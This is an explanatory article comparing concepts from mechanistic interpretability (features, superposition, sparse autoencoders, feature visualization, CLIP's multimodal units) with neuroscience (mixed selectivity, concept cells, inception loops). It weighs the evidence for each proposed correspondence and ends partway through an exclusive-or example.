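# Mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience: which concepts carry over between artificial networks and brains

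## Neurons, features and the methods used to study them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the internal parts of a trained neural network to try to explain what it computes. Neuroscientists have asked the same kind of question about brains for much longer, and the two fields borrow concepts and tools from each other. The sparse autoencoder, now a common tool for analyzing language models, grew out of work on sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the other direction, DeepDream generates images that excite the units of an artificial network, and *XDream* extends this method to living neurons in the visual system.

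Some of the ideas shared between the two fields are claims about how brains and networks work. Researchers have proposed that superposition, the storage of more features than a network has units, corresponds to mixed selectivity, the dependence of one neuron's firing on several variables. They have also applied dictionary learning, which describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few elements, to brain recordings to look for meaningful components, and have searched visual cortex for counterparts of the image features that vision networks learn. Some of these comparisons are based on measurements, while others are so far based only on resemblance.

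### What a unit computes and what a recording measures

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each input from the previous layer by a weight, which is set by training. It adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws its examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier that uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two earlier units have activities 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3. With no bias, the sum is 0.7, and so is the output. If the second activity rises to 4, the sum falls to −0.2 and the output is zero. At any moment, the activities of a layer form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

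Theorists often model a biological neuron like an artificial one, as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed selectivity* that dendrites and synapses add further nonlinearities. The larger practical difference is in what an experimenter can observe.

A neuron's output is a train of spikes, brief electrical pulses that a nearby electrode can pick up. Electrodes time spikes precisely but typically reach only a sparse subset of relatively active cells, according to *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), twelve laboratories made 699 probe insertions in 139 mice. Sorting software grouped the spikes into 621,733 sources, some of which combined several cells. Strict quality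 checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 108 per insertion. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that records 1,536 channels at once, four times as many as its predecessor.

Calcium imaging covers more cells but measures spikes indirectly. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, and a fluorescent protein makes the calcium visible under a microscope. The signal lags behind the spikes, smooths them out and distorts their size. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* presents recordings of about 75,000 neurons from a single mouse. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that one imaging technique can record up to a million neurons, though only about twice a second.

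Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method in humans, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. Its smallest unit of measurement is the voxel, a small block of tissue. *A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* estimates that a voxel of two cubic millimetres in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, reflects some 300,000 to 500,000 neurons. A voxel can respond more to one line orientation than to others, but researchers usually assume this comes from an uneven mixture of cells inside it, so its response is weak evidence about how any one cell behaves.

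Researchers studying an artificial network have none of these problems. As Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* explains, they can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and return later to exactly the same units. They also know every connection and its weight. Biologists have made some progress on mapping connections. For the mouse with 75,000 imaged neurons, they used an electron microscope to map more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though they have so far proofread only a subset of the neurons. The difference in access affects negative results most. A researcher can establish that no unit in a layer responds to curves by checking every one, whereas a physiologist who finds no such neuron can draw that conclusion only about the neurons sampled.

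### Features and selectivity

A feature is a property of the input that a network or brain represents, such as an edge, a dog's snout or text in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and settled on a loose definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a unit of its own. Many researchers also hypothesize that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of unit activities. Under this hypothesis, if two features have strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the layer's activity is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. A feature represented by a single unit is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

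Two older terms, "tuning curve" and "receptive field", come from the study of the senses. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a line, and its shape can help to distinguish between explanations. For example, in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, attention to a place multiplies a neuron's whole orientation curve by a constant, rather than shifting it upward or narrowing it. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its response. The simple and complex cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in V1 both respond to stripes at a particular orientation inside their receptive fields. Simple cells also need the light and dark bands to be in particular positions, while complex cells respond wherever in the receptive field the bands fall, as Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026)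 recall in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

Many units and neurons have no such tidy description. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. For example, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues synthesized images to excite the unit, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that it isn't detecting a subtle property common to all three. Polysemantic units make connections harder to interpret, because a weight between two units with five meanings each could reflect 25 different relations. Biological neurons can also appear polysemantic. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a visual neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It also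 notes that the neuron may be responding to a smaller visual element that all three share but people fail to notice, so whether features count as unrelated is partly the observer's judgement.

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when its firing depends consistently on several statistically independent variables, usually ones the experimenter has varied on purpose. Tye and colleagues call the selectivity linear if a weighted sum of the variables describes the response, and nonlinear otherwise. Suppose a cue alone adds 3 spikes per second to a neuron's firing rate and a context alone adds 2. The mixing is linear if the two together add 5 and nonlinear if they add 12. It is also nonlinear in a neuron that fires only when both are present. Whether the mixing is linear affects what downstream cells can compute.

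Superposition, unlike either of these, is a hypothesis about a whole layer or population. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and reading one feature picks up some interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far the result extends to real networks. Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's core hypotheses.

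A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two units might represent only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Because these directions are rotated away from the unit axes, each unit's activity changes with both features, and both units look polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than units.

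### Sparse dictionary learning

If features do lie along directions that match no single unit or neuron, some method has to find the directions. Sparse dictionary learning does so by minimizing

||x − Dz||² + λ||z||₁

Here x is one activity pattern, with a number for each unit or neuron. D is the dictionary, a table of numbers in which each column is an element, an activity pattern with the same number of entries as x. The list z holds the coefficients, which give the amount of each element in the mixture, so Dz is the reconstruction. The first term adds up the squared differences between the pattern and its reconstruction. In the second, ||z||₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily that sum is penalized. The method fits a separate z to each pattern and a single D to all of them. The columns of D must have a fixed magnitude, because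 otherwise making the elements larger and the coefficients smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

An example with two neurons and three elements shows what the penalty does. Let the pattern be x = (3, 4), let the elements be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set λ = 1. Three units of the first element plus four of the second reproduce the pattern exactly, with a penalty of 7. Five units of the third element also do so, with a penalty of 5. The lowest total is 4.75, which comes from using 4.5 units of the third element, with a penalty of 4.5 and a squared error of 0.25. The method therefore attributes the activity of both neurons to one element and slightly underestimates its strength.

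If λ were zero, the exact solutions would tie. The preference for one shared cause over two separate ones comes from the assumption that few elements are present at a time, not from the data in this pattern. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this assumption in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. A large collection of texts or images spans many concepts, but a single sentence or picture contains only a few. This is also why the dictionary may have more elements than there are units or neurons.

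Minimizing the objective afresh for every pattern is slow. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to estimate z in one pass, by the formula

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a table of learned weights and b and c are learned constants. It subtracts b from the pattern, takes weighted sums, adds c, and sets negative results to zero, which is what any layer of ReLU units does. A second table of weights, playing the part of D, turns z back into a reconstruction, and training adjusts everything together to lower the same error and the same penalty. Another common version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients.

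The encoder's single pass is faster than full minimization but can miss solutions that minimization would find. In the example, if the rows of W are the three elements themselves, b is zero and c is (−4, −4, −0.5), the encoder returns (0, 0, 4.5) for the pattern (3, 4), which is exactly the best answer. For the pattern (3, 0) it returns (0, 0, 1.3), although full minimization would give 2.5 units of the first element and none of the third. Training would find better constants than these, but even a trained encoder can miss some solutions.

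### Images made to excite a unit or a neuron

Feature visualization uses optimization to find what a unit responds to. It starts from a random image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activity, changes the pixels to raise that activity, and repeats. Most versions also keep the image from dissolving into noise. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the unit's activity, so Olah and colleagues treat the method as evidence of what causes the unit to respond. The method may find one kind of image that excites the unit and miss another, so they compare its results with the dataset images that produce the strongest responses. The picture that excites a unit most, whether synthesized or picked from a dataset, is called its most exciting image.

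The calculation requires the weights, which nobody has for a biological neuron. XDream works without them by showing images to the neuron and evolving new ones, in real time, from those that produced strong responses. The other solution is to build a model of the neuron and optimize images on the model. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, named this four-step procedure the inception loop.

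1. Record. They showed 5,000 natural images to awake mice, plus another 100 images ten times each, while imaging more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in V1.
2. Fit. They trained a network to predict every neuron's response from the image, with corrections for eye movements, pupil size and running. Its accuracy reached 77.8% of what the noise in the recordings allowed.
3. Optimize. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they adjusted an image until the predicted response stopped rising.
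4. Show again. Over the following days they presented the new images to the same neurons, alongside other images for comparison.

The fourth step tests whether a result holds for the neurons or only for the model. Of 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to their synthesized image than to the one a simpler linear model produced. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while only ten neurons showed a significant difference the other way. Models also tend to overestimate responses somewhat. When Ding and colleagues ran the same loop with several different images per neuron, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum, the measured responses averaged 75%. Researchers now also synthesize such images for fMRI voxels, as in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, and these images too are only predictions until someone views them in a scanner.

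### Four grades of support

Claims that a concept "carries over" between networks and brains may rest on very different evidence, so it helps to sort that evidence into four grades.

| Grade | What it requires | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | A stated similarity, with no common measurement | A unit and a neuron both respond to pictures of snails, so a researcher calls both of them spiral detectors. |
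| Measured match | The same quantity in both systems, compared with a control | Tuning curves for spiral tightness correlate at 0.6 between neurons and a trained network, and at 0.1 between neurons and an untrained one. |
| Tested prediction | A finding in one system, stated first and then looked for in the other | Spiral units respond only to clockwise spirals; a laboratory writes this down, records from monkeys and finds the same bias. |
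| Causal test | A change to the shared component, with the predicted effect on behaviour or downstream activity | Silencing the spiral units makes the network confuse snails with pebbles, and silencing the spiral neurons does the same to monkeys. |

A measured match needs a control because two large collections of responses will nearly always contain some pair that looks alike. Stating a prediction first guards against choosing the resemblance after seeing the data. Shi and colleagues similarly rank claims about features inside a single network, with successful decoding near the bottom and claims that require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour near the top.

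An inception loop changes the stimulus but does not intervene on the brain's components, so under this scheme even a successful one is not a causal test. It also doesn't show by itself that a finding carries over from networks to brains, because its predictions come from a model fitted to the same neurons. It becomes evidence of transfer when the images reveal something that researchers had already described in a network trained for another purpose.

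A method built for artificial networks can be useful for studying neurons even if the two systems don't share a mechanism. Sparse dictionary learning will return a dictionary for almost any set of numbers, and gradient ascent will return an image for almost any model that takes images as input. Researchers therefore need a separate measurement to establish whether the neurons contain what the method found in the network.

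## The view that brains and networks share features and a way of encoding them

Some researchers expect such measurements to show that brains and artificial networks have a lot in common. They think certain features may be basic building blocks of vision that any system will develop when it learns to see. They also think that brains and networks both use superposition, which means storing more features than they have neurons or units. Either idea could be true without the other. A brain could contain the same features as a network but give each one its own neuron, or it could hold quite different features in superposition.

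### Features, circuits and universality

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about artificial networks. The first is that features are the basic elements of a network and correspond to directions in its activity. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out an understandable computation. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They described all three as speculative, but thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be wrong. They had in mind Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839, which also made three claims. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken.

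One example of a circuit is a group of units in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. Some units detect heads facing left, and others detect heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers, and both excite later units that respond to dog heads facing either way. A researcher can identify this arrangement from the weights, then test that interpretation by predicting what editing a weight will change and making the edit.

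Universality matters most for the comparison with brains, but Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple visual features recur in several network designs, and in networks trained to classify places instead of objects. They also recognized that correlated units in two networks may not detect the same feature. A fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, for example, respond to many of the same photographs. To demonstrate universality convincingly, researchers would need to characterize several features carefully, find the same features in many networks, and show that similar weights connect them.

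They were nonetheless tempted to extend the idea to brains. Curve detectors, which they had found in every substantial vision network they examined, were already thought to exist in biological vision. Some neuroscientists had also suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a feature found in networks before anyone had looked for it in animals. They thought that correctly predicting a feature in animals from networks would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

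By 2021 Olah sounded more confident. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared networks to animals that share an anatomy. He said of some low-level visual features, which seem to mirror results from neuroscience, that "we have found them in humans". He also described units that respond both to pictures of a person and to the person's written name, a kind of response researchers had previously seen only in human brains.

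### Five features in two dimensions

Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggested how a network might store its features. One of the middle layers has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving it a unit of its own. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it frees units for other work. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two.

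In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features in advance, so it is hard to prove that this is what the network is doing. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by making up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct it:

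h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the network's direction for one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network measures how far the activity h points along that feature's direction, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU. Any overlap between directions causes interference at this step.

When they trained this network on five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at full strength, and for simplicity that every direction has length 1 and the bias is zero.

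| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | cos 72° ≈ 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | cos 144° ≈ −0.81 | 0 |

The larger errors are negative, so the ReLU removes them. This reduces the sum of the squared errors on the four absent features from 1.5 to 0.19. This is why Elhage and colleagues say that negative interference adds no error when only one feature is present.

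A negative bias can also remove the positive errors. If the directions have length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, feature 1 comes out at 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours at 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The drawback is that the bias makes weak features too small, so a feature at half strength comes out at 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

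The scheme works much less well when two features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, again with directions of length 1 and no bias, they interfere with each other and each comes out at only 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, comes out at 0.62, so the network's output is strongest for the wrong feature.

This matters less when features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 2% of inputs. If each is present in half, two or more coincide in 81%. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on features that are nearly always present represent only the most important ones, as many as there are dimensions, at right angles to each other. As features become rarer, the networks start to store additional ones in superposition. Networks without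 the ReLU don't benefit from superposition, no matter how rare the features are.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt about what these small networks do. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in larger networks too, but suspected that the neat geometry was partly due to their set-up. They also found preliminary signs of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give the wrong answer. But Bereska (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition and found that training a network to resist such inputs can increase the number of features it represents, whereas one would expect that number to fall if superposition caused the weakness.

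### What the idea owes to neuroscience

Elhage and colleagues state that superposition is not a new idea. They describe it as very closely related to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of values, most of them zero, from a few measurements. They also relate it to the distributed and population codes of neuroscience, in which a pattern of activity across many neurons carries the information. They regard their own contribution as directly demonstrating superposition in a network whose true features they knew.

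They add that neuroscientists use "distributed" in more than one sense, and give the example of an animal that must represent sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. A purely local code uses one neuron for each item, such as the red triangle, so it needs sixteen. A distributed code could use four neurons for shape and four for colour, or it could number the items in binary, which takes only four neurons. Only the binary code resembles superposition, because it represents more items than it has neurons. It works perfectly if the animal sees one item at a time, but fails if several appear together. A code can even use every neuron for every feature without superposition, like the two rotated directions described earlier.

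The two fields also use sparse coding in opposite directions. Neuroscientists have usually treated neurons as the sparse code, with each neuron standing for one element of the image. Elhage and colleagues apply sparse coding to the activity of the units, hoping to find sparse features hidden in it. They mention one proposal from neuroscience that fits their picture more closely, in which a brain area computes with a sparse code and compresses it to send it to another area through a limited number of nerve fibres. Because their small networks could also compute the absolute values of features held in superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggest that all neural codes might be compressed to some degree, including those that areas use internally, though they had no recordings to test this.

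### An argument that covers both systems

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic case that one theory can cover both brains and networks. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). The revision describes the evidence for superposition in neural networks as ample, a considerably stronger claim than Elhage and colleagues made in 2022. Both versions argue in three steps.

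**Identifiability.** Imagine that a list of hidden variables, z, describes a scene, with one number for each thing that might be in it. The world turns this list into an image, and a network turns the image into activity, y. Both of these steps are complicated and nonlinear. For instance, adding the pixels of an elephant picture to those of a pink ball picture gives a blur, and not a picture of an elephant with a ball. Identifiability theory studies when one can recover hidden variables from the data they produce. Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem that Patrik Reizinger and others proved in 2024. It covers networks that classify objects, with a linear final step, and whose training has reached the lowest possible error. Under some further assumptions about how the images arise, the whole path from z to y is linear, even though each half of it is not:

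y = Φz

Φ has one column for each feature, like the dictionary D. If the equation holds, the activity for an elephant and a ball together is the sum of the activity for each alone. Klindt and colleagues tested this in an image network and found that the sum resembled the activity for the combined picture. Over ten examples, the resemblance was clearly above baseline in the network's activity (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples illustrate the claim well but are weak evidence that it holds for networks in general.

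**Compressed sensing.** Suppose that there are N features, that at most K of them are present at once, and that M neurons carry them. Compressed sensing theory states that one can recover the features with high probability if

M ≥ C · K · log(N/K)

where C is a constant that depends on the details. Take 10,000 features with 10 present at a time. N/K is 1,000, whose natural logarithm is about 6.9, so M must be at least 69C. If C is 1, then 70 neurons are enough. If C is 4, it takes 277. Both numbers are tiny beside the 10,000 neurons that a code with one neuron per feature would need. Klindt and colleagues leave out the constant when they plot this condition for real networks, so their curves show how the requirement grows but not exactly where the limit lies.

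The number of neurons required depends far more on how many features are present at once (K) than on the total number of features (N). Doubling N to 20,000 raises the requirement only from 69C to 76C, whereas raising K from 10 to 100 raises it to 461C. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is present a fixed fraction of the time, K grows in proportion to N, and so must the number of neurons. If each feature is present one time in a thousand, the formula allows superposition to represent at most about 145/C features per neuron. That is still a large number, but it falls short of the exponential capacity that people sometimes associate with high-dimensional spaces.

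For an experimenter, M is the number of neurons recorded, not the number in the brain. The mouse recordings described earlier yielded about 108 well-isolated neurons per probe, which would be enough in this example if C were 1 but not if C were 2.

**Interpretability.** Nobody has a list of the true features of a real scene to compare the recovered features with, so Klindt and colleagues propose checking whether people can make sense of them. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture, as a neuron that responds to elephants is easier to interpret than one that responds to elephants and balls. In one test, people see a few words that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, and have to pick the odd one out. A 2012 study they cite, by Brian Murphy and others, compared a sparse code for words with a standard dense one. People scored 92% on an interpretability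 test with the sparse code and 46% with the dense one. However, the two codes predicted fMRI responses about equally well, so a code can evidently become much easier for people to understand without describing the brain any better.

Another weakness of human judgements is that they depend on how each person interprets the words. If people are asked to pick the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android", one may think of fruit and pick "android", while another may think of operating systems and pick "orange".

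Several of the assumptions behind this argument are doubtful when the system is a brain.

| Assumption | How it stands for a brain |
|---|---|
| A definite set of hidden variables generates what the system sees. | Controversial for any system. Klindt and colleagues reply that it is enough if one can extract the features from the data. |
| The system learned to classify objects, and its training reached the lowest possible error. | Doubtful. Animals learn mostly without labels and use vision for much besides naming objects. |
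| There are as many neurons as hidden variables, and the variables are dense (the theorem in the first step needs this). | Doubtful, and in conflict with the second step, which needs fewer neurons than variables and sparse variables. |
| Only a few features are present at once. | Plausible for objects in a scene. Doubtful for a property such as spatial frequency, since random visual noise contains every frequency. |
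| Activity is exactly a weighted sum of the features. | Doubtful. Neurons respond differently to repeats of the same image, and a variable such as an object's pose may not fit on a straight line. |
| Sparse coding can find the feature directions without knowing them in advance. | Uncertain. The standard guarantee assumes known directions, and sparse autoencoders do not achieve the best possible recovery even in theory. |
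| The features that people find easiest to interpret are the true ones. | Doubtful, particularly for other species. |

The conflict in the third row is the most serious because it also affects artificial networks. The theorem establishes a linear map only for networks with room for every variable, and a network in superposition by definition lacks that room. Klindt and colleagues list this among their open questions. A linear map in a system with superposition is a reasonable hypothesis supported by some evidence, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

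They also acknowledge that simply adding features loses information about which features belong together. A blue triangle with a red square gives the same sum as a red triangle with a blue square, although people can easily tell them apart. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and a full theory of either system would have to solve it.

Klindt and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on universality. Some researchers have found that sparse codes from different networks converge on similar concepts, while others have found that features sometimes differ between networks. Klindt and colleagues suspect that these disagreements are due to imperfect methods such as sparse autoencoders. They may be right, but if so, a failure to find shared features would be only weak evidence against the theory until better methods exist.

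They extend their argument to the brain mainly by proposing that clean selectivity in some neurons is equivalent to a unit responding to a single feature, and that mixed selectivity in others is equivalent to polysemanticity. In 2023, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had already looked for interpretable directions in recordings from monkeys. The 2025 preprint also concedes that population codes seem common in motor control but less so in visual areas, and leaves open why.

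### Neurons and units that respond to one person

The best-known resemblance between brains and networks involves cells that respond to a particular person. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made any neuron fire, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in them.

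They recorded 993 sources of spikes, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were mixtures of a few cells. Of the 993 sources, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One hippocampal neuron responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session.

With so many cells and pictures, some patterns like this might arise by chance. The researchers therefore scored how well each cell's firing separated the pictures of one subject from all the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated the same score for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. For 51 of the 132 responsive sources, the real subject scored higher than all 99 random groups, with a median score of 0.94.

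Eight of the 132 sources responded to both a person or object and its written name. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Another source, which combined several cells, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House. The firing thus followed what the patient believed the picture showed, which is hard to explain by any visual property of the buildings.

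Researchers now call such neurons concept cells, but not all of them define the term the same way. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, the term covers only neurons that respond to exactly one picture and to its written name, as 86 of 314 selective neurons did. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* applies it to neurons that prefer one picture, without testing whether they respond to names.

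Quian Quiroga and colleagues reasoned that each cell probably also responds to several subjects that the patient was not shown, so they did not conclude that each concept has a neuron of its own. Some of their cells responded to two different people. They also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a half-hour session with fewer than a hundred pictures included a cell's only preferred subject.

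Sixteen years later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns by matching images with their captions. They studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each unit, they synthesized images that excited it, collected the dataset images that excited it most, and tested it on pictures of English words. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and of spiders, and to the written word "spider". For comparison, a person-detecting unit in an earlier network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

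They examined a unit for Donald Trump most closely, labelling about 650 images by hand. Of the images that drove the unit more than 30 standard deviations from zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his associates, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. In a sample of 50 units from the layer, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

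Goh and colleagues were cautious about the comparison with brains and thought the term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into these units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also notes that CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it recognizes, and represents them with combinations of units. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco unit. A later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traces how each unit affects the network's output and finds that a unit typically corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars.

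There are other differences between the two cases.

- **Position and function.** The CLIP units belong to a network that recognizes images. Concept cells are in a region that serves memory and begin to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe them as building blocks for memories of events, and contrast them with the more distributed codes of the neocortex.
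- **Sensory detail.** Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, tested human neurons with both written and spoken names, and argue that neurons in this region tend not to represent sensory details. CLIP's image units receive no sound, and some of them respond to quite superficial properties, such as words ending in "-ing".
- **Sampling.** Goh and colleagues could search a whole layer with an enormous number of images and pick out the best examples. A patient sees about ninety pictures, so a concept cell may well look more selective than it is.

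Neither group showed the same pictures to patients and to CLIP. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues later made a direct comparison in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), using fMRI recordings of five people who had seen 50 images 35 times each. For every pair of images, they calculated how much the activity patterns differed in the brain and in each network. They then measured how well the brain's differences agreed with each network's. As a group, networks trained on images together with text or sound matched the hippocampus better than networks trained on images or text alone.

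This only weakly supports the comparison. Across the whole hippocampus, the participants' patterns were not consistent with one another, so Choksi and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 30 most strongly activated voxels. CLIP on its own was not significantly better than ResNet, a similar network trained only to classify images. The multimodal networks also had an advantage in the fusiform region, part of the visual system, so the effect was not specific to the region where concept cells are found. The experiment also could not test whether any one cell responds to both a face and a name, because a voxel averages over many neurons and the participants saw only images.

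Other comparisons have used electrodes. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) identifies sites in patients' brains where a network that combines vision and language predicts activity better than networks that use only one. The combined networks were no better than the others at language or at classifying scenes, so general quality is unlikely to explain their advantage. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* compares a face network with recordings of neurons. The network's middle and later layers corresponded best to monkey IT, the late stage of visual cortex, and its top layers to the human medial temporal lobe. Some of its units were selective for one person and others for several, as in the brain. This finding is closer to the original observation, though it covers only faces, not written names.

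On the scale set out earlier, the likeness between individual concept cells and individual CLIP units is an analogy. It was not a tested prediction, because Goh and colleagues already knew about concept cells when they found the units while exploring CLIP. The comparisons of whole populations are a measured match, though a weak one for the hippocampal scans. Causal evidence exists only for artificial networks. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), altering similar units in a language model connected to an image encoder removed the corresponding concepts from its captions. The human studies described here recorded from neurons without altering them, so they cannot show what a person would lose if a concept cell stopped firing.

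## The view that mixed selectivity serves computation

Many neuroscientists think brains mix variables because a neuron that receives the mixtures can respond to combinations it could not otherwise detect. Superposition would explain mixed selectivity differently, as the result of having too few neurons to give each feature its own. If these neuroscientists are right, a mixed neuron is not a compressed record of separate features, and a brain would benefit from it even if it had enough neurons for every feature.

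Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) begin *Why neurons mix* by noting that when monkeys learn a demanding task, it engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for flexible behaviour. If each neuron could do only one job, two or three such tasks would use up the whole region. Fusi and colleagues conclude that neurons must do several jobs, and ask what the brain gains from this.

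Their answer comes from artificial networks. As Tye and colleagues recount, Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network, had a middle layer with random connections to the inputs. The random mixtures let a simple output unit separate patterns that it could not have separated using the inputs alone. Neuroscience has therefore already taken the idea from artificial networks as mathematics, but whether brains use it is a separate question.

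### Exclusive-or

Tye and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The smell indicates that the fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat the fruit it finds only if it matches the smell. Let a stand for the smell and b for the fruit it finds, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. A neuron that signals the mouse not to eat has to fire when a and b differ. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR.

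Suppose the warning neuron is a linear readout, which adds up its inputs with some set of weights and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It receives input from three neurons, which fire at rates a, b and a + b. The third has linear mixed selectivity. For any weights, the total is ua + vb for some numbers u and v. The readout must stay silent when a and b are both 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must fire when only one of them is 1, so u and v must each exceed the threshold. Because the threshold is not negative, u + v then exceeds it too, and the readout wrongly fires when both are 1, so no choice of weights gives the right response in all four conditions. Geometrically, the four conditions lie in one plane, and no straight line in it separates the matches from the mismatches.

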